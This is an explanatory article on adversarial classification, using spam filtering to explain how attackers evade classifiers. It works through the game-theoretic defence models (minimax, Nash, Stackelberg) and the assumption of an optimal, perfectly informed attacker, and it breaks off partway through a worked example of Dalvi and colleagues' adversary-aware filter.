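# Can a classifier defend against a perfectly informed adversary? The assumption of optimal attack in adversarial classification

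## What does it mean to classify against an informed attacker?

Adversarial classification means sorting items into classes when someone alters some of the items to get them misclassified. The standard example is email spam filtering, where spammers rewrite their messages until the filter lets them through. The detection of malware, credit card fraud and network intrusions has the same structure. Researchers in several of these areas had noted the problem before *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described it in general form as a game between a classifier and an adversary. An informed attacker is an adversary who knows something, perhaps everything, about the classifier before choosing what to send.

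### How a filter weighs evidence

A classifier works on features, which are measurable properties of an item. In the simplest spam filter, each feature records whether a particular word occurs in the message. Sahami, Dumais and colleagues built an early filter of this kind in 1998, described in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*. To the words they added about 35 phrases, such as "be over 21", and about 20 other properties, such as the sender's domain type and the share of symbols in the subject line, and they kept the 500 most informative features. On 251 test messages, the filter caught 94.3% of the junk using words alone. With the added features, it caught 98.3% and blocked no legitimate mail.

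The filter classifies each message as malicious or innocent. A false positive is an innocent message that it blocks, and a false negative is a malicious message that it delivers. These errors are rarely equally harmful. A user can delete an unwanted advertisement in a second, but may never find out that the filter blocked a job offer.

Sahami and colleagues used naive Bayes, a classifier that adds up the evidence of each feature as if the features were independent within each class. It starts from messages that people have already labelled, and counts how often each feature value occurs in spam and how often in legitimate mail. For a new message x, with feature values x₁ to xₙ, it computes the log odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the malicious and the innocent class:

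log [P(malicious | x) / P(innocent | x)] = log [P(malicious) / P(innocent)] + Σᵢ log [P(xᵢ | malicious) / P(xᵢ | innocent)]

The term before the sum reflects how common spam is overall. Each term inside the sum is the contribution of one feature, positive if that value is more frequent in spam and negative if it is more frequent in legitimate mail. Suppose that half of all mail is spam, and that the word "free" occurs in 20% of spam and 2% of legitimate messages. Its presence contributes log(0.20/0.02), about 2.3 in natural logarithms. Suppose that "meeting" occurs in 1% of spam and 10% of legitimate messages. Its presence contributes about −2.3, and a message with both words comes out at zero, an even chance either way. (Absent words contribute too, usually very little, and the example leaves them out.)

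Naive Bayes assumes that words occur independently, which is false of real language. "Credit" and "card" tend to appear together, so naive Bayes counts their evidence twice. Sahami and colleagues doubted their filter's probabilities for this reason, but after inspecting the values they judged that a strict cut-off would still work.

That cut-off is where the costs of the errors come in. Write U(a, b) for the defender's utility when the filter assigns class a to an item whose true class is b. Blocking a message has the higher expected utility when

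P(malicious | x) / P(innocent | x) > [U(innocent, innocent) − U(malicious, innocent)] / [U(malicious, malicious) − U(innocent, malicious)]

The numerator is what the defender loses by blocking an innocent message instead of delivering it, and the denominator is what the defender loses by delivering a malicious message instead of blocking it. If blocking an innocent message is nine times as bad as delivering spam, the fraction is 9 and its logarithm is about 2.2. The message with "free" in it scores 2.3, which is above 2.2, so the filter blocks it. Adding the word "meeting" lowers the score to zero, so the filter delivers the message even though the sales pitch is the same.

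Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues argued in *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering* that the right cost ratio depends on what happens to a blocked message. If the system deletes it unread, a ratio of 999 is reasonable, which means blocking only when the probability of spam exceeds 99.9%. If the system returns the message and asks the sender to use a private address, a ratio of 9 is enough, or even 1 if the recipient does not mind the extra work for senders. They tested all three ratios on 2,412 messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. With their fullest text processing, the filter caught about 83% of the spam at a ratio of 1, 78% at 9 and 63% at 999. At 999, a single mistaken block counted as worse than having to delete all 481 spam messages by hand, and the filter beat having no filter only when the number of features was exactly right. They concluded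 that the filter was not viable for a system that deletes what it blocks.

### Why past mail stops being a guide

Nobody had rewritten the spam in that collection to beat the filter under test. Most machine learning likewise assumes that the data a classifier meets in use come from the same distribution as its training data. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, regard violations of this assumption as the fundamental vulnerability of learning algorithms, and attackers can cause them at will.

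Naive Bayes spam filters worked well at first, as Dalvi and colleagues recount, until spammers began to insert words typical of legitimate mail and break up telltale words with punctuation. When engineers adapted the filters, spammers found new tricks. The survey *Wild Patterns* (2017) describes one such exchange. In 2005 spammers moved their text into attached images, where filters that read only text could not detect it. Defenders responded with signatures of known spam images and software that extracts text from pictures. Spammers then covered the images with random noise, much like that in the CAPTCHAs websites use to block spam bots.

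Spam would change even if nobody filtered it, because products and fashions change. Machine learning researchers call this concept drift, and they have methods for it, such as retraining on recent data. Those methods do not solve the adversarial problem because, as Dalvi and colleagues point out, they allow the data to change over time but do not allow that change to depend on the classifier.

Suppose a spam filter blocks the word "mortgage". Under ordinary drift, the share of spam that mentions mortgages changes for reasons unrelated to the filter, and retraining lets the filter catch up. Under attack, spammers switch to "m0rtgage" because the filter blocks the original spelling, and retraining on the new spelling gives them a reason to change it again. Formally, drift makes the distribution of malicious messages depend on time, while an attacker makes it depend on C, the classifier in use,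 so P(x | malicious) becomes P(x | malicious, C).

This makes filters hard to test. An engineer who compares two filters on last year's mail learns which does better against messages that spammers wrote to beat some other filter. *Wild Patterns* gives an example with two hypothetical classifiers. One is more accurate on untouched data but loses accuracy quickly as attacks grow stronger, so a designer who had simulated those attacks might well deploy the other.

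### Evasion, and what the attacker knows

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes a malicious input so that a trained classifier mistakes it for an innocent one. In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the data from which the classifier learns. Huang and colleagues describe a poisoning attack on the spam filter SpamBayes, in which the attacker sends messages containing a whole dictionary of ordinary words. Once the filter has trained on these messages as spam, it gives legitimate mail containing the same words higher spam scores, and the victim may switch it off. Defences against poisoning act on the training data, for example by discarding any message that makes the trained filter measurably worse. The question of the perfectly informed adversary concerns evasion rather than poisoning.

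Attackers differ in how much they know. *Wild Patterns* divides what an attacker might know into the training data, the feature set, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. An attacker with complete knowledge has all four and can compute the score of any message before sending it. Against naive Bayes, this attacker knows the threshold and how much each word contributes to the score, and can use them to choose which words to add.

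An attacker with partial knowledge usually knows what kind of features and algorithm the defender uses, but not the training data or the parameters. Such an attacker can gather similar mail, train a substitute filter on it, write a message that evades the substitute, and try that message on the real target. The message often evades the target too, because models trained for the same task tend to have similar boundaries between the classes.

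An attacker with only query access submits inputs and observes the classifier's output, which may be a numerical score or just a verdict. Huang and colleagues cite John Graham-Cumming's demonstration at a 2004 spam conference, in which a second statistical filter used feedback from the target filter to find words that would get a message through. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, reports that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier. NIST calls attacks with complete, partial and minimal knowledge white-box, gray-box and black-box, respectively.

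Even a black-box attacker knows something about the classifier. *Wild Patterns* points out that someone trying to evade a malware detector has to know whether it examines a program's code or the program's behaviour when it runs. Adding code that never executes does not help evade a detector that monitors behaviour. An attacker with complete knowledge may still struggle to carry out an attack. A spammer has to send an email rather than a list of feature values, and Huang and colleagues observe that it can be hard to construct a real message that yields the desired features.

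Being informed is also different from attacking optimally. An optimal attack is the permitted change with the highest payoff after costs, given what the attacker believes about the classifier. A spammer whose beliefs are false can therefore attack optimally and still fail. Even a spammer who has the filter's source code might not make the effort to use it, and so attack less than optimally.

### Choosing a filter as a move in a game

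Since each side's result depends on what the other side does, researchers describe the contest with game theory. A small invented example shows the main ideas. The defender can deploy either a filter tuned to the expected attack or a cautious filter that handles every attack moderately well. The numbers are the defender's losses.

| | The expected attack comes | Another attack comes |
|---|---|---|
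| Tuned filter | 1 | 10 |
| Cautious filter | 4 | 4 |

A best response is the choice that gives a player the best outcome, given what the other player does. The tuned filter is the defender's best response to the expected attack, because it loses 1 instead of 4. The cautious filter is the best response to any other attack, because it loses 4 instead of 10. If the defender is unsure which attack is coming and assigns probability p to an unexpected one, the tuned filter has an expected loss of 1 + 9p, while the cautious filter has a certain loss of 4. The tuned filter is therefore better as long as p is below one third.

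A minimax defence is the choice whose greatest possible loss is smallest, and it is chosen without using the probability of each attack. The tuned filter can lose 10 and the cautious filter at most 4, so minimax selects the cautious filter, however unlikely the attack that causes the loss of 10 may be.

The remaining two ideas depend on what the attacker wants. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. The first case is a zero-sum game, in which the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses. Here the tuned filter and the expected attack are not an equilibrium, because the attacker would switch attacks and raise the damage from 1 to 10. The cautious filter and the other attack are an equilibrium, because the defender would lose more by changing filters and the attacker would gain nothing by changing attacks. In a zero-sum game, minimax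 strategies and equilibrium strategies are the same.

In a Stackelberg game one side commits first and the other sees that choice before responding. Here the defender deploys a filter, the attacker studies it, and the attacker then picks a best response. The defender reasons backwards. Deploying the tuned filter would bring on the other attack and a loss of 10, while deploying the cautious one costs 4, so the defender again chooses caution. With L for the defender's loss, A for an attack and A*(C) for the attacker's best response to classifier C, the two rules are:

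Minimax: choose C to minimise the largest L(C, A) over all permitted attacks A

Stackelberg: choose C to minimise L(C, A*(C))

The minimax solution can differ from the Nash and Stackelberg solutions when the attacker has aims other than hurting the defender. Suppose that the other attack means rewriting the message so heavily that it no longer sells anything. A spammer who wants sales will then send the expected attack whichever filter the defender chooses. The tuned filter is now the right choice in both the Nash and the Stackelberg game, with a loss of 1, while minimax still prescribes the cautious filter, with a loss of 4. *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) argues that a minimax strategy is often too pessimistic for this reason. A fraudster wants to profit from stolen account details, which is not the exact opposite of an email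 provider's aim of catching spam without blocking real mail.

The order of moves can also matter. Suppose the other attack is worth the extra effort against the tuned filter but not against the cautious one. If the defender tunes, the attacker switches to the other attack. The defender then turns cautious, the attacker returns to the easier, expected attack, and the defender has reason to tune again. No pair of fixed choices is stable, which resembles the spam arms race. A defender who must commit to one filter that the attacker can see still does best with the cautious one, at a loss of 4.

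Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024) report in *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* that most researchers who compare the two settings consider sequential play more realistic. For evasion, they let the defender move first, because the filter is already running when the spammer writes. If two attacks benefit the attacker equally, the defender should assume the attacker will choose the more damaging one. When the spammer is indifferent between the two attacks on the tuned filter, the defender therefore counts a loss of 10.

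A Stackelberg game in which the attacker sees the whole classifier is the natural model of a perfectly informed attacker. Brückner and colleagues consider it a pessimistic approximation, since neither email providers nor credit card companies publish full descriptions of their security measures. The simultaneous game has weaknesses too. According to Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, a defender can safely play a Nash equilibrium only if the attacker is rational and plays the equilibrium too, there is only one equilibrium, and the attacker has no information about the classifier before acting. Calculating the equilibrium also assumes common knowledge, meaning that each side knows the other's costs, payoffs and beliefs, and knows that the other knows its own. The condition that the attacker has no advance information fails as soon as the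 attacker can probe the filter, which a spammer can do by opening an account with the same email provider and sending test messages to it.

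## Why do defence models assume the best possible attack?

A spammer who sends test messages to a filter learns roughly what it will let through. Defence models usually assume a far more capable attacker. They assume that the attacker knows the classifier, computes the best possible change to each input, has goals and costs that the defender knows, and moves last. Many papers make all four assumptions together, but any one of them can be false while the others are true, and the arguments for them differ.

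### Four separate assumptions

An attacker who knows the classifier still needs skill and effort to compute the best change. *Gaming security by obscurity* (Pavlovic, 2011) describes how cryptographers came to ignore this distinction. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, assumed an attacker who knows the system and has unlimited computing power. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman dropped the assumption of unlimited computing power because real attackers have finite machines. But cryptographers still tacitly assume that if some feasible program could break a system, the attacker will find it. Pavlovic calls this attacker an "omnipotent programmer" and doubts that the assumption is much more realistic than unlimited computing power, though the continuing success of hackers seems to support it.

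Defence models assume that the defender knows the attacker's goals and costs. Suppose a spammer can add innocent words to a message. If every word has the same cost, the best words to add are those with the most negative weights. If the cost depends on length, short words become more attractive. A defender who is wrong about the spammer's costs will predict the wrong words, even if the spammer chooses optimally.

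Whoever moves last can respond to what the other side has done. In Brückner and Scheffer's Stackelberg model, the attacker moves last. In *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries* (Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton, 2010), the defender moves last, observing how the malicious items have changed and then retuning the classifier. Brückner and Scheffer object that an attacker who moves first reveals how the data will change before the defender commits, which leaves the defender with a simple learning problem. Both orders occur in the same arms race. Spammers adapt to a fixed filter between updates, and at each update the defender can look at what they have sent.

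### Why not rely on secrecy?

The nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, writing about military communications, held that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Shannon's version was "the enemy knows the system". According to *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025), relying on obscurity is risky at best and creates a false sense of security at worst. The objection is to obscurity as the main protection, so a defender may still use it as one measure among many.

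*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) applies Kerckhoffs's principle to classifiers. It allows the defender a small secret if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. For example, the defender may keep secret the random noise drawn afresh for each input, but not a single fixed vector added to every output, because an attacker can work out the vector by comparing the observed output with the expected one.

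The word weights of a spam filter are hard to keep secret and hard to replace after a leak. Every verdict the filter returns reveals a little about them. The user of a cipher can change the key in a moment, but retraining a filter on similar mail produces similar weights, because they reflect real differences between spam and legitimate mail that anyone with a mailbox can study.

A defence that withstands an attacker with complete knowledge also withstands one who knows less, as long as both can make the same changes, but the reverse does not hold. Carlini and colleagues therefore see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence, and regard withstanding one as a bare minimum.

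Kerckhoffs's principle supports the assumption that an attacker knows the system, but not the assumption that the attacker will make the best use of that knowledge.

### A bound that covers every permitted attack

Defence models also assume the most damaging attack mainly because doing so can yield a guarantee. If the worst permitted attack causes a loss of 4, every other permitted attack causes a loss of at most 4. The defender does not have to forecast which attack will come or know what the attacker wants. Brückner and Scheffer point out in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* that the minimax solution gives a defender with no information about the opponent's goals the lowest possible upper bound on loss.

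Looking for the worst case can also expose rare accidents. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random cases. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, while a deliberate search for failures may find it.

Lanckriet, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, in *Minimax Probability Machine*, derived a guarantee from very little information. They assume that the defender knows only the mean and covariance of the features in each class, which describe where the class is centred and how it spreads. An imaginary opponent may then choose any distributions that have those means and covariances. The classifier is linear, so it computes a weighted sum of the features and compares the sum with a threshold. Let d be the distance between a class's average sum and the threshold, measured in standard deviations of the sum. Whatever distribution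 the opponent chooses, the probability that a member of the class falls on the wrong side is at most

1 / (1 + d²)

At d = 2 this bound is 20%, and at d = 3 it is 10%. If the sums followed a normal distribution, the actual error rates would be about 2.3% and 0.1%. The minimax classifier makes d equal for the two classes and as large as possible. Lanckriet and colleagues show that a defender who assumes normal distributions gets the same boundary but predicts a lower error.

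Test accuracy was higher than the guaranteed accuracy on each of five standard classification problems. With a linear boundary, test accuracy was 97.2% on breast cancer data, compared with a guarantee of 84.4%. On diabetes data it was 73.8%, compared with a guarantee of 31.2%, which is worse than random guessing. Nobody had tampered with these data, so the comparison shows how loose the bound can be in ordinary use but doesn't test its value under attack. The bound also no longer applies if an attacker shifts the mean of the malicious class, because that shift is outside the permitted set.

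Other minimax models describe more directly what an attacker may change. Brückner and Scheffer report that El Ghaoui, Lanckriet and Natsoulis (2003) put a box around each training example and minimise the worst-case loss over all positions inside the boxes. *Nightmare at Test Time* (Globerson and Roweis, 2006) lets the opponent delete up to K features from each input, which for a spam filter could mean removing K telltale words.

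Against a linear classifier, the most harmful deletions are the K features that contribute most to the correct answer. Suppose that filter A gives three words in a spam message the scores 4, 0.5 and 0.5, and filter B gives each of them 1.5. Filter A has the higher total, 5 against 4.5, but the worst single deletion leaves it with 1 and filter B with 3. Training against the worst deletion therefore spreads the weight over many words.

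In a test on artificial data, Globerson and Roweis deleted one highly informative feature with varying probability. The error of an ordinary classifier rose with that probability. The minimax classifier, which they had trained for the worst deletion, had roughly the same error however often they deleted the feature.

They also considered a weaker opponent who must delete the same K features from every message. This assumption is less pessimistic, but they found no efficient way to solve the resulting problem unless the possible deletions are few enough to list. When the stronger opponent chooses separately for each message, standard software can solve the problem. Assuming a more powerful attacker can therefore make the defender's calculation easier.

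Each of these guarantees covers only the attacks the model permits, so it does not cover a spammer who removes K + 1 words. A guarantee also requires the defender to find the worst attack, or at least to bound the damage it can do. Carlini and colleagues note that computing the worst-case loss exactly is usually intractable and that researchers must approximate it, as they do in the adversarial training of neural networks.

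### Predicting a self-interested attacker

If the attacker wants sales rather than damage, a defender who wants to do better than minimax has to predict what the attacker will do. Here the assumption of optimality serves a different purpose, which is to make the prediction specific enough to calculate with. Assuming that the attacker will choose the most profitable change narrows the possibilities to one attack, or a few equally good ones, which a computer may be able to find, whereas assuming only that the attacker will make some mistake rules out almost nothing. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of predictions that influence what they predict, likewise attributes the mathematical convenience of such models to their precise account of how people respond.

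In Brückner and Scheffer's 2009 model, the defender and the attacker act simultaneously. The defender chooses the weights of a linear classifier, and the attacker chooses how much to raise or lower each feature of each input. The defender tries to minimise classification errors plus a penalty for a complex classifier. The attacker tries to minimise blocked messages plus a penalty for distortion, since a spam message has to keep its sales pitch.

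Each side's best choice depends on the other's, so Brückner and Scheffer looked for a Nash equilibrium and for conditions that guarantee there is only one. If there were several, the two sides might aim for different ones. Their theorem required several conditions, including that a higher score always benefits one side and harms the other. Christian Kanzow later found a flaw in the proof, and in 2012 Brückner and colleagues replaced the theorem with one that has new conditions on the losses, the penalties and the importance of individual messages.

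Even a unique equilibrium is safe to play only if the attacker also follows it and knows nothing about the classifier in advance. Brückner and Scheffer warn that both sides may do arbitrarily badly if the attacker deviates or if the two sides follow different equilibria. If the attacker has advance information, the equilibrium is no longer guaranteed to be the defender's best choice. Brückner and colleagues suggest treating the contest as a series of simultaneous games if the defender can retrain on every attack.

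### The Stackelberg prediction game

Brückner and Scheffer's 2011 model, the Stackelberg prediction game, drops the condition that the attacker must know nothing in advance. The defender publishes the classifier, and the attacker responds to it. Let w be the classifier's list of weights and w·x the score of an input x, where a high score means malicious. The attacker changes N inputs from xᵢ to x′ᵢ at a cost of

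J_A(w, x′) = Σᵢ cᵢ ℓ(w·x′ᵢ) + (ρ / 2N) Σᵢ ‖x′ᵢ − xᵢ‖²

The function ℓ is the attacker's loss from a given score, and cᵢ is the importance of message i. The last term is the cost of distortion, which grows with the square of the distance between the original and the altered input, and ρ sets how expensive changes are. The defender has a similar cost J_D, made up of classification errors and a penalty for large weights. The game is then an optimisation on two levels:

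Defender: choose w to minimise the largest J_D(w, x′) over all x′ in R(w)

Attacker: R(w) is the set of all x′ that minimise J_A(w, x′)

Such problems are hard to solve. Even when every function in them is linear they are NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient method for all cases. Brückner and Scheffer therefore restrict the attacker's loss to smooth convex functions, whose slope never decreases as the score rises. They also assume that every combination of feature values corresponds to some real input. Under these assumptions they prove that the optimal attack has a simple form:

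x′ᵢ = xᵢ + τᵢ w, where τᵢ = −(N / ρ) cᵢ ℓ′(w·x′ᵢ)

Here ℓ′ is the slope of the attacker's loss. The optimal attack shifts each input along the classifier's weight vector, because moving it at right angles to that vector would distort the message without changing its score. The attacker stops when the benefit of lowering the score a little further no longer exceeds the penalty for the added distortion.

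Suppose that "free" has a weight of 3 and "meeting" a weight of −4. With τ = −0.1, the attacker changes "free" by −0.3 and "meeting" by +0.4. The message moves a distance of 0.5 and its score falls by 2.5. Changing "meeting" alone by 0.5 would lower the score by only 2.

The result reduces the attack to one number per message. Standard software can then solve both levels together, though the solution may be only locally optimal. In the simplest version, the attacker's loss is the score itself, and the game becomes the training of a support vector machine, a classifier that tries to leave a margin between the two classes, but with uneven margins. The defender leaves more room on the spam side, where the attack will come from. If all messages are equally important, the margin is 1 + κ on that side and 1 − κ on the legitimate side, where κ increases as changes become easier for the attacker.

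The assumptions behind this result are restrictive. A spammer cannot remove a fraction of a word, and in Brückner and Scheffer's email data each feature records only whether a word is present. Squared distance also treats deleting the product's name the same as deleting a filler word. The theorem excludes an attacker whose loss is the exact opposite of the defender's, because the two losses cannot both be convex unless they are linear. Benfield and colleagues do not require the attacker's loss to be convex or the best response to be unique, and assume only that both cost functions are sufficiently smooth.

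Security researchers still commonly assume that the attacker observes the defence and then optimises against it. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026), the defender chooses which points of a network to protect. The attacker sees this choice with certainty and computes the best route around those points. The paper justifies this order of moves on the grounds that the defender commits first in practice.

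### Is the classifier worth deploying?

Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues assume rational play to predict how well a classifier will work after both sides have adapted. Their example is a system that detects computers hijacked by malware to send spam. It raises an alarm when a machine sends more than a certain number of emails, and at first it works very well. The attackers then reduce the number of messages per machine, though not to near zero, because that would earn them nothing. The defender can lower the threshold, but only until the system starts to flag too many legitimate machines.

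At equilibrium, neither side gains by changing its strategy. The system is worth deploying if it still catches enough hijacked machines at that point. Otherwise, the defender has to change the game, for instance by adding features that are harder to disguise. In the simulations, some features that worked well at first became ineffective in the long run.

The defender can also raise the attacker's costs. In online lending, for instance, a lender who asks for proof of home ownership makes it more expensive for applicants to falsely claim that they own a home. The lender can predict the effect of this check before introducing it by rerunning the model with the higher cost. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues assume that each side knows the other's payoffs, and argue that defenders can estimate these payoffs in some fields, for example from the money that borrowers spend on improving their profiles.

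### When the attacker does something else

In the earlier example, a defender who believes that the spammer wants sales deploys the tuned filter and expects a loss of 1. But the spammer may send the other attack by mistake, out of malice, or because the rewritten message sells better than the defender thought. The loss is then 10, whereas it would have been 4 with the cautious filter. Brückner and Scheffer similarly point out that a Nash equilibrium strategy can leave the defender with a larger loss than a minimax strategy if the attacker is willing to become worse off to cause harm.

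The difference is visible in what each method guarantees, with L(C, A) again standing for the defender's loss:

Minimax classifier C₁: L(C₁, A) ≤ V for every permitted attack A

Best response C₂ to a forecast attack F: L(C₂, F) ≤ L(C, F) for every available classifier C

V is the smallest worst-case loss that any available classifier can achieve. A minimax classifier is guaranteed to lose at most V against every permitted attack, including weak ones. A best-response classifier is guaranteed only to do at least as well as any other available classifier against one particular attack, which doesn't limit its loss against other attacks.

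A defence designed for an optimal attacker is also safe against a less capable one if the optimal attack is the one that does the defender the most damage, as in a zero-sum game. A minimax defender then never loses more than V when the attacker makes a mistake. If the two sides' interests are not exactly opposed, the attacker's mistakes can hurt them both. The Stackelberg prediction game assumes a perfectly informed attacker who optimises perfectly. A defence based on it still carries this risk, because it prepares for the attack that is best for the attacker, which may not be the one that does the defender the most damage.

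*Beyond Best Response* (2026) found that, in a game about deceiving attackers, a moderately error-prone attacker did more damage than one who always chose the best option. The attacker in this game tends to choose better options, and a parameter λ sets how reliably, from random choice at zero to a perfect best response as λ approaches infinity. The defender's result was worst at a λ of about 0.5. The game does not involve a classifier, and the value of 0.5 is specific to it, but a defender who prepares a spam filter for the attacker's most profitable move faces the same kind of risk.

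### The modellers' own doubts

Some researchers who work with these models question the assumption of a perfect attacker. According to *Performative Prediction*, the Stackelberg prediction game is one of the origins of strategic classification, which studies people who adjust their features to get a better decision, such as a loan. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, examine what follows if they are perfectly rational and perfectly informed. Everyone who finds it worthwhile to reach the threshold moves exactly to it, and nobody stops just short. The model therefore predicts sudden jumps in behaviour that often do not appear in real data.

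Jagadeesan and colleagues also show that the model is fragile. A stable classifier is one that is optimal for the data that people produce in response to it. If any fraction of people, however small, does not behave perfectly strategically, no stable classifier exists. The decision rules that are optimal under the standard assumptions also impose a greater "social burden" than those that are optimal under any other assumptions in a broad class of behavioural models. Social burden is roughly the effort that deserving people must make to be accepted. In spam filtering, this would be the trouble honest senders take to get their mail delivered. Jagadeesan and colleagues propose a model in which people respond imperfectly, with some random noise, and show that it reduces these problems.

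Dalvi and colleagues called the assumption that the opponent plays optimally "highly unrealistic" for their problem, and added that standard game theory gives no guidance on how to play when the opponent doesn't. They assumed that each side knows the other's parameters, but conceded that this is unlikely in practice, where each side can generally make only a rough guess. Their plans for future work included accounting for real adversaries, who will often act suboptimally.

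They also considered Nash equilibria generally impossible to compute. Only five yes-or-no features allow 32 possible messages, and since a classifier can label each message malicious or innocent, there are about 4.3 billion possible classifiers. Each further feature squares that number, and the best general algorithms they knew of could take time exponential in the number of choices.

They therefore dropped the equilibrium requirement but still assumed an optimal attack, for a single round. The attacker makes the best change against an ordinary filter that ignores manipulation, and the defender then builds the best classifier against that change. This requires less of the spammer than equilibrium play, because the spammer only has to find the easiest way past a known filter, without anticipating the defender's response. The defender's classifier is still the best response only to a predicted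 attack, and the model gives no bound on the loss if the spammer does something else.

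## How does a classifier infer manipulation if it assumes the optimal attack?

If a defender can predict how a spammer will rewrite any message, the defender can also work backwards from a message that has arrived to the messages the spammer might have started with. Dalvi and colleagues built a spam filter on this idea. For each incoming message, the filter adds up the probabilities of all the spam that an optimal attacker would have turned into that message, then compares the total with the probability that an innocent sender wrote the message as it stands.

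This section uses one invented example throughout. Spam and legitimate mail are equally common, and plain naive Bayes blocks any message whose log odds of being spam are above 0. A spam message, m, has log odds of +3. The spammer cannot remove anything from m but can add any of three words, A, B and C, which are more common in legitimate mail than in spam. A and B each lower the log odds by 2, and C lowers them by 1.5. Each added word reduces the spammer's payoff by 1, and getting the message delivered increases it by 20.

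### Five assumptions

Dalvi and colleagues derive their filter from five assumptions:

1. Both sides have complete information. The spammer knows the naive Bayes model that the defender trained, and each side knows the other's costs and payoffs.
2. The spammer believes that the defender is unaware of any attack and uses plain naive Bayes.
3. The defender believes that the spammer makes the optimal attack on plain naive Bayes.
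4. The spammer has not tampered with the training data.
5. Every change to a feature costs something, and changing a feature directly never costs more than changing it by way of some third value.

Under the first two assumptions, the spammer knows everything about plain naive Bayes, but the defender has already replaced it with a filter that expects the attack. The spammer is therefore not perfectly informed, since a perfectly informed attacker would know the filter actually in use. The assumptions put the defender one step ahead, with a correct model of a spammer who is still attacking the old filter.

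The fourth assumption lets the defender estimate what spam looks like before anyone disguises it. The fifth later eliminates most of the filter's computation.

### The cheapest disguise

The spammer wants the lowest-cost altered version of m that naive Bayes accepts as innocent, which Dalvi and colleagues call the minimum cost camouflage of m. Adding one word is not enough, since even A or B leaves the log odds at +1. Adding any two words is enough. A and B bring the log odds to −1, while C with either of them brings the log odds to −0.5. Each pair costs two units. If the spammer breaks the tie by choosing the largest drop in log odds, the optimal attack adds A and B.

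The spammer makes the change only if it costs less than a successful delivery is worth. The spammer sends a message unaltered if naive Bayes already accepts it or if disguising it would cost more than 20 units.

For a real filter with thousands of features, finding the cheapest disguise is an optimisation problem. Write gap(x) for the amount by which the log odds of message x exceed the threshold. The spammer's problem is then:

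Minimise the total cost of the changes, subject to: total drop in log odds ≥ gap(x), with at most one new value for each feature

This is a form of the knapsack problem, an NP-hard problem in which someone chooses among items with different weights and values to fit the most value into a bag. If every word is equally hard to add, the spammer can add the strongest good words first, but this rule can fail when some words are harder to add than others.

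Suppose that each character costs a spammer 0.1 units and the spammer needs a drop of 3. "Linguistics" gives a drop of 3 for 1.1 units, "syntax" a drop of 2 for 0.6, and "verb" a drop of 1 for 0.4. If the spammer starts with the word that gives the largest drop, "linguistics" is enough, at a cost of 1.1. If the spammer starts with the word that gives the largest drop per unit of cost, the choice is "syntax" and then "linguistics", for 1.7. The cheapest choice is "syntax" and "verb", for 1.0.

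Dalvi and colleagues solve the problem by dynamic programming, which builds the answer from the answers to smaller problems. They round the log odds to whole steps and define M(i, w) as the lowest cost of achieving a drop of w using only the first i features. Then

M(i, w) = the smallest value, over all options for feature i, of [cost of the option + M(i − 1, w − drop from the option)]

Leaving the feature unchanged is one of the options, with no cost and no drop. For the three words, the calculation fills in this table of lowest costs:

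| Words considered so far | Drop of 1 | Drop of 2 | Drop of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "verb" | 0.4 | impossible | impossible |
| "verb", "syntax" | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| "verb", "syntax", "linguistics" | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The algorithm computes each entry using only the row above it. To fill in the last entry, it compares the cost of using "linguistics" (1.1) with the cost without it (1.0). The running time is proportional to the number of steps in the gap times the total number of feature values. Dividing the gap into finer steps gives a more exact answer but takes longer.

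The algorithm can also quickly rule out messages that aren't worth disguising. If no change reduces the gap by more than 2 per unit of cost and delivery is worth 20, then closing a gap above 40 costs more than delivery is worth.

*Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) models each possible combination of a website's features as a point in a network. Links between points represent the changes an attacker can make, and each link has a cost. A shortest-path search finds the lowest-cost route from a phishing site that the detector catches to a version that it accepts. The result is exact for the changes allowed, but a real attacker with a limited number of queries may never find that route.

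### From the disguise back to the original

The filter now has to run the attack in reverse. Write A(x) for the message that the spammer sends when starting from spam message x, and use + and − for the malicious and innocent classes. Dalvi and colleagues replace the ordinary probability of a message in spam, P(x′|+), with its probability after the attack:

P_A(x′|+) = Σ P(x|+), summed over every x for which A(x) = x′

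The classifier gives a message x full weight if the optimal attack would turn it into x′, and zero weight otherwise. In *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach*, Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018) attribute these weights to the assumption of common knowledge. A defender who knows the spammer's beliefs and preferences can work out which attack the spammer will choose, but a less certain defender would have to assign a probability to each possible attack.

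The other terms in the calculation stay the same. The share of mail that is spam does not change, and neither does P(x′|−), because the spammer cannot alter other people's legitimate messages.

To apply the formula to the example, the filter needs to know how often the three words occur in spam. Let the odds of each word appearing be 0.05, so that one spam message contains it for every 20 that don't. Since only relative sizes matter, let the probability of m in spam be 1. Suppose that the filter receives m with both A and B added. Four spam messages could lie behind it:

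| Original spam message | Relative probability | Log odds | Optimal attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| m | 1 | +3 | add A and B |
| m with A | 0.05 | +1 | add B |
| m with B | 0.05 | +1 | add A |
| m with A and B | 0.0025 | −1 | send unaltered |

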